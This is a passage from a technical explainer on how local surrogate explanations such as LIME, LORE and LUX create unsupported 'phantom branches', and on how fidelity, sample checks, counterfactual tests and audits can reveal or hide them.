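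LIME's results are much worse than the others on every measure, but Burger warns that the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. LIME's sampler draws features independently and also spreads its samples over the whole training table instead of a small neighbourhood. Since independence alone had a modest effect in the shuffled versions, the wider spread may be the main reason. A sampler that drew complete records from the whole table would help separate the two effects, but the experiment didn't include one. A different top-ranked feature also doesn't prove that LIME's explanation was wrong, because joint resampling was only a point of comparison, not the correct answer.

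### Comparing whole sets of samples

Other checks compare the distribution of the artificial samples as a group with that of the real records. Cinquini and Guidotti used several, including one that compares the distribution of each feature separately and one that trains a classifier to tell real records from artificial ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the artificial records pass this check.

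Both checks can miss the fault that leads to phantom branches. On the 6×6 grid from the earlier example, the real records lie on the diagonal and the artificial samples fill all 36 points. Each feature is evenly spread from 1 to 6 in both sets, so comparing the features one at a time shows no difference. Logistic regression, one of the two classifiers that Cinquini and Guidotti used, can separate the sets only with a straight line. Both sets are symmetric around the same centre, so it would do no better than guessing, even though five in six artificial samples lie off the diagonal. A classifier that could use the absolute difference between x1 and x2 would identify those samples.

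The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a more sensitive comparison. It looks for a function whose average differs as much as possible between the two sets:

MMD = sup over h in H of [ average of h over set A − average of h over set B ]

where H is a large family of smooth functions, scaled so that none can become arbitrarily large. On the grid, the averages of x1 and x2 are 3.5 in both sets, but the average of x1 · x2 is 15.2 for the real records and 12.25 for the artificial samples. A difference of this kind reveals that the artificial samples have lost the correlation.

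Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, applied MMD to LIME's samples for text and images. They tested for *data shift*, a difference between the artificial inputs and similar real ones, and for *label shift*, a difference between the black box's outputs on the two sets. For text, they explained the classification of 717 messages from internet newsgroups and compared LIME's samples for each message with the nearest training messages. The table gives the share of messages for which the test found a significant difference:

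| Size of each set | Data shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 47% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.9% |

For images, the test found data shift in every case when each set had at least five members, and label shift in every case even with two. Rahnama and Boström used randomly chosen pictures from the predicted class as real neighbours, because searching all of ImageNet for the most similar ones would have taken too long. Any picture with blanked patches would differ from such a set.

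These results show that LIME's samples differ from real data, but they don't show that the difference matters. LIME makes text samples by deleting words from one message, so the samples share a vocabulary that other messages don't have. With enough samples, a statistical test will detect even a harmless difference. Rahnama and Boström found that greater shift was associated with lower fidelity only in certain cases.

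With ten samples, almost every message showed data shift, but fewer than half showed label shift. Part of this gap may arise because the two tests differ in sensitivity. Still, the gap suggests that a black box can give fairly ordinary outputs for unusual inputs. Label shift affects the surrogate more directly, because the surrogate learns from those outputs.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Real records often occupy only a thin part of the space that their features span. The records on the grid's diagonal have two features, but a single number is enough to locate each of them because they lie along a line. *Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) measures how many dimensions the data occupy near a given point, without requiring knowledge of the data's shape in advance. *Improving the Quality of Explanations with Local Embedding Perturbations* (Jia, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) uses LID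 to check artificial neighbourhoods.

The idea is to count how quickly new records appear as one looks farther from the point. Along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of records within reach, and on a plane it quadruples it. If F(r) is the probability that a record lies within distance r of the point, then

LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

and the local intrinsic dimensionality is the limit of this as r goes to zero. If F(r) grows like rᵐ, the formula gives m, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a plane. In practice, one estimates it from the distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest real records, in increasing order:

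LID ≈ −1 / [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(rⱼ/rₖ) ]

with the sum running from j = 1 to k − 1.

Suppose four real records lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. A sample at position 0 is at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from them, and the estimate is 1.27. If the sample moves three units sideways off the line, the distances become 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5, and the estimate rises to 3.16. When the sample is farther away, its distances to the records are more similar, so the ratios in the formula are closer to 1 and the estimate is larger. An artificial sample can therefore have an estimate higher than the number of features, and a high estimate is a sign that the sample lies away from the data.

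Jia and colleagues compare the average local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of the artificial samples with the LID of the target, both measured against the real training records. In their illustration, the target's LID was 1.54. A good artificial neighbourhood had an average LID of 1.73, and its surrogate's boundary was close to the true local boundary. A bad one had an average of 3.61, and its surrogate's boundary was far from the true one.

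They also measured several generators on a data set with two features, where the targets averaged 1.37. Their own method, LEAP, which samples within a subspace fitted to nearby records, averaged 1.4. A method that fills a ball reaching to the nearest record of the other class averaged 2.4, one that follows the gradient of the black box averaged 6.9, and LIME-style random noise averaged 18.4.

An LID close to the target's doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The gradient method had a much lower LID than random noise in this test, but Jia and colleagues describe the two methods' explanations as similar in quality. They then treated logistic regressions on 11 real data sets as black boxes and compared each explanation with the true coefficients. The ball method gave worse explanations than random noise on all 11, although it had come much closer to the targets' LID in the two-feature test.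 They don't report LID for the 11 data sets, so the comparison is indirect. But the result makes sense, because a logistic regression depends on the same weighted sum of the features everywhere, so one can estimate its coefficients as well from samples far from the data as from samples near them.

The estimate can fail on tables of whole numbers or categories, where an artificial sample may be identical to its nearest real record. The distance between them is then zero, and the formula requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The grid has two records at each point of the diagonal, so this would happen for every artificial sample on the diagonal.

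### Unusual samples don't always create phantom branches

Most of these checks do not use the black box's outputs, but whether a phantom branch appears depends on those outputs. If the black box does not use x2, the phantom leaf on the grid disappears, but 30 of the explainer's 36 samples still match no real record, and a strict anomaly check would flag all 30.

Even artificial samples close to real data can make the tree add a leaf that contains no real records. Suppose the black box outputs 1 only when x1 and x2 are both at least 4, and the explainer uses only the 16 points on the diagonal or one step away from it. Each of these samples either matches a real record or is one step away from one. The split x1 ≥ 4 is right for 15 of them and wrong for (4,3), so the tree adds the split x2 ≥ 4. The new leaf for x1 ≥ 4 and x2 < 4 contains only that artificial sample.

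So even a perfect result on a sample check can't rule out a phantom branch. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods that keep samples close to the data have a related problem, because they rely on an additional model of the data that someone also has to verify. Anomaly checks need verifying too, since their results depend on how one scales the features, encodes the categories and chooses the number of neighbours.

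## How can one measure the parts of an explanation that no real record supports?

The most direct check on a finished surrogate tree is to send real records through it and count how many reach each leaf. These should be held-out records, which neither the black box nor the surrogate has learned from. The *phantom-branch fraction* is then

phantom-branch fraction = (branches that no held-out record reaches) / (all branches)

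On the 6×6 grid, where every real record lies on the diagonal, one of the tree's three leaves contains no real records, so the fraction is 1/3. This fraction counts each leaf equally, however little of the neighbourhood it describes. The unsupported leaf holds only 3 of the 36 artificial samples, so weighting the leaves by their artificial samples would give 8% instead of 33%.

The fraction describes the whole tree, but a user usually sees only the target's rule and perhaps a counterfactual or two. For a counterfactual, the number of real records in its branch is more informative. For the target's rule, one can remove a condition and count again how many real records the rule covers. On the grid, the rule "x1 ≥ 4 and x2 ≥ 2" covers six records. Removing the second condition leaves the count at six, while removing only the first raises it to ten. This count also works for methods like Anchor,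 which produce a rule without a tree.

### Fractions for LUX, EXPLAN and LORE

In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa measured the fraction for three methods on synthetic data with a growing number of features. Some of their results are:

| Dimensions | LUX | EXPLAN | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 15% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 17% | 26% |
| 20 | 0% | 17% | 24% |
| 30 | 0% | 14% | 20% |
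| 40 | 0% | 17% | 22% |
| 49 | 0% | 19% | 28% |
| Average of all 47 rows | 0.2% | 17% | 21% |

They conclude that the fraction grows with the number of dimensions for every method except LUX. In their figures, LORE's average does rise, from 13% in the ten smallest data sets to 27% in the ten largest, but EXPLAN's hardly changes, going from 18% to 17%.

Bobek and Nalepa also ranked the methods on each data set, from 3 for the best to 1 for the worst. The mean ranks were 3.00 for LUX, 1.61 for LORE and 1.39 for EXPLAN. LUX had the lowest fraction in every row, but EXPLAN had a lower fraction than LORE in 35 of the 47 rows, so the full table would give EXPLAN a mean rank of about 1.76 and LORE about 1.24. The published ranks match the first 18 rows, which go up to 21 dimensions, so they may come from an earlier, shorter version of the experiment. The caption above the ranks also refers to "all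 real datasets", but the appendix describes the data as synthetic.

The design makes it hard to tell what causes LORE's increase. From the smallest data set to the largest, the number of records grows from 1,000 to 12,250, and the number of informative features and the number of clusters in each class both grow from 2 to 24. A tree needs more branches to separate more clusters, and many of those branches will be small. LORE's fraction might therefore have risen even if the number of features had stayed the same. Adding uninformative features to one fixed data set would isolate the effect of dimension. The number of dimensions is also uncertain, because the fractions are reported for 4 to 49 dimensions while the description of the data lists 8 to 53 features.

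Bobek and Nalepa were also testing their own method. LUX fits its tree mostly to real records, so its design nearly guarantees a low fraction of empty branches. The result confirms that the design works as intended, but it doesn't show how many of LORE's and EXPLAN's empty branches are due to artificial samples, because some branches would be empty by chance in any tree.

### How much does an empty branch prove?

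If a branch holds a share q of all cases, the probability that none of n independent held-out records falls into it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a branch that holds 1% of cases, that probability is 0.37 with 100 records and 0.05 with 300. A count of zero in a small test set is therefore weak evidence that no real cases fall into the branch.

The same calculation shows how large the branch might be after a count of zero. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

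| Held-out records | Probability that a 1% branch is empty | Largest plausible share after a count of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

Holding out 30% of the German credit data sets aside 300 records. A branch that none of those records reach could still describe 1% of applicants, which would be 500 people a year at a bank with 50,000 annual applications.

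The bound of 3/n applies to one branch chosen in advance. Someone who examines all 20 branches of a tree and wants 95% confidence in all the bounds together needs a bound of about 6/n for each empty branch.

These chance zeros can add up to a large phantom-branch fraction. Suppose a tree has 20 branches. Ten hold 9% of applicants each and ten hold 1% each, so none is a phantom. With 100 held-out records, between three and four of the small branches will be empty on average, and the measured fraction will be about 18%, slightly more than EXPLAN's average in the table above. With 300 held-out records, it would be about 2.5%.

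The measured fraction of empty branches therefore needs a baseline, such as the fraction in a tree fitted to real records. The baseline tree should use the same learner, the black box's labels and the same number of leaves, and the empty branches in both trees should be counted with the same held-out records. If LORE's tree has 28% empty branches and the baseline has 20%, only the difference of eight percentage points is evidence against the artificial samples. If the target has few real neighbours, the baseline tree has to cover a wider region, which makes the comparison less exact.

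LUX is a partial baseline in Bobek and Nalepa's experiment, because its fraction of almost zero suggests that chance alone rarely left a branch empty on these data. But LUX can split on two features at once and produced the simplest rules in their tests, so its trees may have had fewer and larger branches than LORE's. The largest data sets probably also had enough held-out records to make chance a poor explanation for LORE's 28%. Even a tenth of 12,250 records would almost always include one from a branch that holds 1% of cases, though it could easily include none from a much smaller branch. The number of branches per tree would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give it.

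Counting the black box's training records as well would increase n, but it can make a branch look better supported than it is. A flexible black box sometimes changes its prediction in a tiny region around one unusual training record. A branch for that region would contain that record but might never be reached by another applicant.

### Can a path connect a counterfactual to a real record?

A counterfactual may also depend on an accident of the black box's training. A random forest, for instance, can flip its prediction in a small pocket where no training record has the label it predicts there. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) proposed an early test for this in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training record and the black box's prediction stays the same along the whole path.

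Nobody can check every point of a path by querying a black box, so the test replaces the path with a chain of points. All the points must receive the same prediction, and each must lie within a distance ε of the next. To find out how common unjustified counterfactuals are around a target, Laugel and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Find the nearest training record that the black box correctly places in a different class from the target, and draw a ball around the target that just reaches this record.
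2. Sample points evenly in the ball, query the black box, and keep the points that get the same prediction as the record.
3. Link all kept points that lie within ε of each other. Every point that has a chain of links to the record is justified.
4. If some groups of points remain unconnected, extend the search outwards to the next nearest record of that class. Repeat this until each group either connects to a record or stops growing. The groups that never connect are unjustified.

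ε is set to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. The number of samples matters because too few can miss a small pocket, and a large ε can connect points across a boundary that should separate them.

In a further experiment with forests of 200 trees, they selected targets for which more than 25% of the sampled counterfactual points were unjustified and ran three counterfactual methods on them. One was LORE, which they modified to return a point instead of a rule.

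| Data and black box | Targets with unjustified points nearby | Average share of unjustified points | LORE's counterfactuals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 70% |
| Two crescents, forest | 37% | 7.0% | 83% |
| Boston house prices, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 100% |
| Compas, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 98% |

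The other two methods did about as well as LORE or worse, and the lowest score was 63%, on the iris data. The iris scores probably rest on very few targets, since the average share of unjustified points there was so small. The results also depend heavily on the type of black box. A logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because its single straight boundary leaves each class in one connected region.

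The phantom leaf on the 6×6 grid passes this test. The counterfactual (5,1) connects to the real record (1,1) through (4,1), (3,1) and (2,1). Each step has length 1 and the black box outputs 0 at every point, so (5,1) is justified even though no real record reaches its leaf. An isolated region would fail, for instance if the black box output 0 at (6,3) and 1 at all the points around it.

This difference may partly explain why LORE did well here but had many phantom branches in Bobek and Nalepa's experiment. The test is also fairly easy to pass. Laugel and colleagues mention that even adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, seemed to be justified in their ongoing experiments.

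In their companion paper on counterfactuals, Laugel and colleagues treat connectedness and closeness to real records as complementary requirements, because a point can be close to a record without a path to it. In one two-dimensional example, 17.8% of the counterfactuals had no connection to real data. In another, their one-neighbour version of the local outlier factor, a ratio that measures closeness, was below 3 for about 87% of one method's counterfactuals and around 14 for the rest. On the grid, if identical records count once, the ratio is 2 for (5,1) and 1.4 for (3,5), the counterfactual from the leaf that does contain records. Neither value is high enough to raise concern, so closeness doesn't clearly identify the phantom leaf either.

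*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) distinguishes the position of the boundary from the presence of data. Counterfactuals were easiest to find when the boundary was near and the region beyond it contained plenty of data. Replacing only the final part of a classifier moved the boundary relative to the data and changed the counterfactuals, but predictive performance stayed almost the same.

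A justified counterfactual can still be bad advice, because the path to a real record may not lead in the direction the applicant moves. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) illustrates this with a random forest. A change in working hours produces the desired prediction, but an applicant who changed them slightly more than the explanation suggested would be refused again.

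### Does the branch reappear in another run?

Another check, which needs no real records, is to generate the explanation again with a new random seed, keeping the black box, the target and all other settings unchanged. A branch that recurs across seeds probably reflects the black box's behaviour, whereas one that appears under only some seeds reflects the random choice of samples.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, showed how much of a tree can depend on that choice. On each of eight data sets, they trained one random forest and then fitted 100 surrogate trees to it. These trees described the whole forest instead of the area around one target, but they also learned from artificial samples, with each sample set nine times as large as the training data. All 100 trees were different on five data sets, and the other three produced 70, 93 and 99 different trees.

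The program then drew more samples, up to 500,000 per split, until the best split was clearly better than the alternatives. The number of different trees fell to between 4 and 41. For a questionnaire on depression, 86 of the 100 trees were identical. For red wine, the most common tree still appeared only 18 times.

Their comparison counts two trees as the same only if every feature and threshold matches. A tree of this depth can have 31 splits. If each split had a 95% chance of recurring, the whole tree would recur only about 20% of the time. A branch passes through at most five splits and would recur about 77% of the time, so it makes sense to compare branches instead of whole trees.

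Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, derived how many artificial samples one needs to select the same surrogate again. Let d be the difference in average error between the best surrogate and a rival, and σ² the variance of that difference for a single sample. The required number is

n > 2 · Z² · σ² / d²

where Z is 1.645 if one accepts a 5% risk that a new set of samples would favour the rival. The factor 2 is there because both sets of samples are random.

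On the grid, the best surrogate is the tree with the phantom leaf, which makes no errors on the artificial samples. The rival tree has the single split x1 ≥ 4 and is wrong on 1 sample in 12. This gives d = 1/12 and σ² = 11/144, so about n = 60 artificial samples are enough to make the phantom leaf reliably reproducible. If the rival were wrong on only 1 sample in 1,000, it would take about 5,400. A leaf's recurrence therefore doesn't show that it contains any real record.

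Using too few repetitions can also make an unreliable branch look stable. A branch that appears in 80% of runs has a 33% chance of appearing in all of the first five. The rule of three applies here too, so a branch that appears in 100 runs out of 100 may still be missing from up to 3% of future runs. Some measures need fewer repetitions. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), which studies feature scores instead of branches, using five runs caused a mild distortion on one data set, and only an explainer that gave random answers needed more runs.

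To count recurrences, one also has to decide when two branches are the same. The Jaccard index that Bobek and Nalepa used for repeated runs compares the features in the rules but ignores thresholds. It therefore treats x2 ≥ 2 and x2 ≥ 4 as the same condition, although they have very different effects on the grid. LUX had the highest index on most data sets. With 49 dimensions, for example, it had 0.93 and Anchor had 0.42. But with 36 dimensions LUX had only 0.42, lower than LORE's 0.45 and Anchor's 0.66.

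Comparing the real records that two branches cover would take the thresholds into account, but it fails for phantom branches because they cover no real records, so the index would be zero divided by zero. A practical solution is to compare which samples from one fixed artificial set fall into each branch.

Someone who can retrain the black box can also check whether a branch depends on the training run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reruns the same modelling and explanation workflow with controlled seeds to separate the sources of variation. One can apply the same approach to trees by first changing the explainer's seed while keeping the black box fixed, then retraining the black box with a new seed while keeping the explainer's seed fixed. A branch that remains under new explainer seeds but disappears after retraining is specific to one trained version of the model. Many phantom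 branches may be of this kind, since flexible models tend to give different predictions where they have no data. An outside auditor usually can't run this test, because it requires the training data and the training procedure.

### Do the explanations of similar cases contradict each other?

Even branches that contain real records can be unreliable. Suppose one clerk receives the rule "if income ≤ 900, then deny" and another, handling a similar application, receives "if age > 23, then grant". An applicant aged 24 with an income of 850 satisfies both rules, which give opposite answers.

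Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, proposed a score for such conflicts. They call it CC-EDU, for Conflict-Conditioned Empirical Disagreement under Uncertainty. The explainer first produces one rule for every record in the data. To score a record's rule, the method compares it with the rules of the k nearest records. Two rules contradict each other if they predict different classes and overlap sufficiently. The overlap is the number of nearby real records that both rules cover, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. In words, the score is:

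CC-EDU of a rule = average over the k neighbours of (overlap × weight), counting zero for each neighbour whose rule does not contradict it

The weight starts at 0.5. It rises by up to 0.3 if the two rules use the same features, and by up to 0.2 depending on the rules' confidence. The definition of the confidence term is unclear, because it introduces the term for rules that predict the same class, but the score excludes pairs of such rules.

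For example, suppose that two of ten neighbours satisfy both rules and nine satisfy at least one. The overlap is 2/9, or 0.22. If the rules use the same features and the confidence term is zero, the weight is 0.8. If no other neighbour's rule contradicts the first one, the score is 0.22 × 0.8 / 10, or about 0.018. Average scores in the experiments ranged from 0.007 on a breast cancer data set to 0.057 on sonar signals.

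The score counts only real records, so it leaves out what Bobek and Mozolewski call "phantom conflicts". On the grid, the rules "if x1 ≥ 4, then 1" and "if x2 < 4, then 0" contradict each other at nine points. None of these points has a real record, so the conflict adds nothing to the score. This is sensible if the aim is to find contradictions that affect real people, but CC-EDU therefore can't detect phantom branches, and a tree with many of them may score zero.

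Bobek and Mozolewski also use the conflicts to repair rules. For two contradictory rules, the method finds the single condition that best separates the conflicting predictions among the real records both rules cover. It adds this condition to the rule that is too general if that rule would still cover the case it was made for. They tested this on six data sets with up to 300 combinations of settings for each. The average reduction in measured contradiction (CC-EDU) was 10.58%, ranging from 5.68% on the sonar data to 13.47% on the iris data.

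They argue that restricting a rule can never increase its score, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Suppose one rule covers six nearby records, another covers three, and two records satisfy both. The overlap is 2/7, or 0.29. If a new condition removes three records that only the larger rule covered, the overlap rises to 2/4, or 0.5, even though the number of disputed records is the same. So the average reduction is an experimental result.

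The F1 score of the rules rose by only 0.12% on average, in relative terms. Bobek and Mozolewski call this score fidelity, but they compared the rules with the true labels instead of the black box's predictions. The score therefore measures accuracy and doesn't show whether the repaired rules describe the black box as well as before. All six tests used LUX, so they don't measure how much LORE's or EXPLAN's rules contradict each other.

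The repair had a larger effect when experts supplied some of the rules. Bobek and Mozolewski trained a random forest to recognise from sensor readings what a coal-cutting machine was doing. They added existing expert rules to the explanations and let the method change only the rules from LUX. The average CC-EDU fell by 69%, from 0.0297 to 0.0092, and the F1 score rose by about 15%.

Anchor, like LUX, can produce rules that contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original Anchor experiments with three data sets and four types of model, and found overlapping rules with opposite predictions in every combination. These contradictions were least common for random forests and most common for logistic regression.

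Two rules that contradict each other can both be correct, each near the case it was made for. But a printed rule usually leaves out the neighbourhood in which it holds, so readers may apply it to everyone who meets its conditions. Bobek and Mozolewski would ideally show the neighbourhood next to the rule, but they consider this rarely feasible when there are many features.

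## Why can a high fidelity score hide the failure?

Papers usually evaluate local surrogates by fidelity, which is usually calculated on artificial samples from the same generator as the fitting data. Phantom branches can raise this score. On the 6×6 grid, the phantom leaf raised the tree's score from 33 to 36 out of 36 samples, although it changed nothing for the real records.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* notes that LIME implementations don't seem to set any samples aside for testing, so a surrogate can fit chance patterns in a small sample and still score well. Testing on new samples would expose this overfitting but not a phantom branch, because the new samples come from the same generator and land in the same empty regions.

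### How each region counts towards the score

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* makes the choice of test inputs part of the definition of fidelity. Let f(X) be the black box's probability for one class, g(X) the surrogate's, and μ the evaluation distribution. The squared disagreement is

D_μ(g, f) = average of (g(X) − f(X))² over inputs X drawn from μ

A value of 0 means perfect agreement. To interpret the square, suppose events happened with probability f. A forecaster who announced g would then have an expected squared error of f(1 − f) + (g − f)². The first term remains even when g = f, so the second is the extra error from using the surrogate's probability instead of the black box's.

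Now divide the inputs into regions A₁, A₂ and so on that don't overlap. The overall disagreement is then a weighted average:

D_μ(g, f) = Σ μ(Aₖ) · Dₖ(g, f)

Here μ(Aₖ) is the share of test inputs in region k, and Dₖ is the disagreement within that region. A region with few test inputs hardly affects the total, however badly the surrogate does there.

On the grid, five-sixths of the artificial samples lie off the diagonal, so the six diagonal positions, where the real records are, account for only a sixth of the score. Two surrogates that each make three mistakes, one only off the diagonal and the other only on it, have the same disagreement of 3/36, or 0.083, even though the first is right for every real record and the second is wrong for half of them.

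### Errors close to the target

Burger's first experiment measured the regions separately. The black box was a neural network trained on 2,000 points that form two interlocking crescents. Burger randomly picked 50 targets from places where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. For each target, the program drew 3,000 samples to fit a logistic regression and another 4,500 to test it. Both sets came from adding normally distributed noise (standard deviation 1) to the target's two features.

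| Distance from the target | Share of test samples | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |

The overall score follows from the table:

0.043 × 0.1094 + 0.174 × 0.0838 + 0.783 × 0.0437 = 0.0047 + 0.0146 + 0.0342 = 0.0535

The published figure is 0.0536, and the difference is due to rounding. Disagreement near the target is twice the overall value but contributes less than a tenth of the total.

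The share of samples near the target depends only on the noise. With two features, the share within distance r of the target is 1 − e^(−r²/2), which is 4.4% for a distance of 0.3. With ten features and the same noise, only about 1.5 samples in a billion would fall that close, so an average over all samples would contain almost no information about the target's immediate surroundings.

The surrogate's probability at the targets differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. This is a large error, because a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have been within 0.01 of the network's probability at every target. When Burger fitted surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions, the disagreement near the targets was almost the same, at 0.1093.

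The choice of targets probably makes the contrast larger than usual. All 50 lie on the decision boundary, where the network's output tends to change quickly. Farther away, the output is often close to 0 or 1, which a logistic curve can match easily. Targets deep inside one class might show the opposite pattern. The noise is also as large as the radius of the crescents, so these neighbourhoods aren't very local. The experiment shows that a good average can coexist with a poor fit at the target, but not how common this is.

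### Target-Model Skill

A disagreement of 0.05 is hard to judge without knowing how much the black box varies. Target-Model Skill (TMS) therefore compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor r on the same inputs:

TMS = 1 − D_μ(g, f) / D_μ(r, f)

Skill values read like R², with 0 meaning no improvement on the reference. Burger's reference was a constant, the network's average probability over the fitting samples. The surrogates' mean skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood, but it fell from 0.795 in the outer region to 0.580 in the middle and 0.258 near the target.

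TMS equals R² when the reference is the black box's average over the test inputs. That average is the best constant prediction for those inputs, so an R² calculated only on the samples near the target could not have exceeded 0.258.

Dividing by a reference doesn't remove the dependence on the test inputs. On all 36 grid points, the tree with one split has a skill of 0.66 relative to a constant, and the tree with the phantom leaf has a skill of 1. On the real records, both have a skill of 1.

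### Scoring on real records

The obvious remedy is to test the surrogate on real records near the target. Burger did this with the Adult census data. Surrogates fitted with LIME's own sampler did worse than surrogates fitted to real neighbours in all ten random splits of the data. For real people, 18% of the LIME-sampled surrogates' outputs were below 0 or above 1, so they couldn't be probabilities, compared with under 4% for the surrogates fitted to real neighbours.

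This comparison favours the surrogates fitted to real neighbours, since they were tested on inputs much like those they were trained on. Burger also gives no scores on the artificial samples, so we can't tell how much better LIME's surrogates would have scored in a conventional test.

Real records are also scarce in small neighbourhoods. If a neighbourhood holds 1% of all applicants, the 1,000 records of the German credit data will include about ten from it. A surrogate that is wrong for 10% of the applicants there has a 35% chance of making no mistake on those ten. Getting 100 records from the neighbourhood would take about 10,000 records in total, and the measured error rate would still have a standard error of three percentage points.

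Testing on the target alone avoids the shortage. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* calls an explanation faithful if it gives the target the same prediction as the black box. But if the target is a real record, it can't fall into a phantom leaf, so a tree can pass this test no matter how many phantom leaves it has.

### How much data does an audit need?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how the shortage affects an auditor who doesn't trust the explanations. A company might, for example, adjust its explanations to make its hiring look fair. The auditor receives a random set of real cases, each with the black box's decision and an explanation of it, and can't submit any other inputs. Each explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple classifier that should imitate the black box within that region.

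An explanation's error is the share of real cases in its region on which the simple classifier and the black box disagree. The auditor wants to know how many explanations have an error above a threshold γ.

The answer depends on the *local mass* of a region, the share of all real cases that fall into it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the smallest local mass among the explanations the "locality", λ, so a low λ means that at least one explanation covers very few cases.

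Their auditing method splits the cases into two sets. It takes the explanations from the first set and counts their mistakes on the cases from the second set that fall into each region. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of cases it needs is at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold and ε₂ the permitted error in the final share. When λ is small, the second term dominates, and halving λ doubles the data required.

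No other method can do much better in the worst case. For every auditing method, there is a black box and a set of explanations for which an estimate from roughly 1/λ cases is wrong at least a third of the time. These explanations can be as simple as Anchor's, with a box-shaped region and a single prediction. Combining weak evidence from thousands of regions with one or two cases each does not avoid this limit, because the proof constructs black boxes that look exactly alike until some region contains enough cases. Particular audits may be easier, since the bound concerns the hardest combination of black box and explanations.

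### Three concentric spheres

An explanation may have to cover a region with a tiny local mass. In an example by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three spheres with the same centre and almost the same radius, and each sphere holds a third of the cases. The black box assigns one class to the inner and outer spheres and the other class to the middle one.

Suppose an explainer uses a linear classifier inside a ball-shaped region. In a large ball, the spheres curve away from any flat boundary, so the classifier makes many mistakes. In a small enough ball, the spheres are nearly flat and a linear boundary can separate two of them, but the ball contains hardly any data. For every target on the outer sphere, either the error is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. The proof assumes d is at least five.

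| Features | Largest local mass if the error is below 1/6 | Cases needed to expect 100 in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | about 2 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | about 116 billion |

Artificial samples don't solve this problem. The spheres have no thickness, so a sampler that fills the ball evenly will almost never hit one. The fidelity score would then depend entirely on how the black box labels the empty space between the spheres.

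The example is extreme. With 20 features, the middle and outer radii differ by less than one part in a million, and few real data sets have opposite classes so close together everywhere. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of images are similarly local in practice, but they base this on published examples and don't measure the local mass. They consider Anchor's explanations auditable for tables with few features.

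They also suggest giving auditors more access to the model. Querying it would give auditors as many labels as they want, but no real cases. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average label in each case's neighbourhood. For a rule with a single prediction, an auditor can use this average to tell how often the rule agrees with the black box. Even if the auditor knows the classifier completely, there may be no fixed number of cases that is enough to estimate these averages, because they also depend on where the cases lie.

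With a known classifier, the data required grow roughly in proportion to the number of cases one can find that lie outside each other's neighbourhoods and each have a neighbour with the opposite label. The problem is therefore hard when many small, separate neighbourhoods lie along a decision boundary, as they often do with local explanations.

### What happens when the population changes

A surrogate that scores well on today's real records may still do badly on next year's. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about such changes. It compares a model built from an explanation with a "ground-truth model", and measures both by their errors on real outcomes. Suppose that their average errors on the original population differ by at most ε₀, but that in some region A the first model's average error is higher by at least δ. If new cases from A replace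 a share w of the population, the first model's average error exceeds the other's by at least

wδ − ε₀

This follows because the unchanged part of the population contributes at least −(1 − w)ε₀ to the difference, and the new part contributes at least wδ.

The same reasoning applies to fidelity, which measures how often a surrogate agrees with the black box. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the black box on every applicant in a region that holds 1% of them and agrees on everyone else, so its fidelity is 99%. If the bank expands and applicants from that region replace a fifth of the population, the error becomes 0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8%, and fidelity falls to about 79%.

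Replacing a share w of the population can lower this kind of fidelity by at most w, so a drop of 20 percentage points requires replacing at least a fifth of the applicants. Li's conclusion that a small shift is enough to expose a wrong explanation is therefore true only of small errors. The theorem limits the change in the ground-truth model's average error to w times the largest possible error. That change can be as much as the error that the shift exposes, although Li's summary describes the model as unaffected.

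Larger shifts can lower R² more. When Eshbaugh replaced the whole test population with the lowest incomes, R² fell by more than half. Going from artificial samples to real records is often a large shift too, and on the grid it moves five-sixths of the probability.

### Two recent comparisons on generated samples

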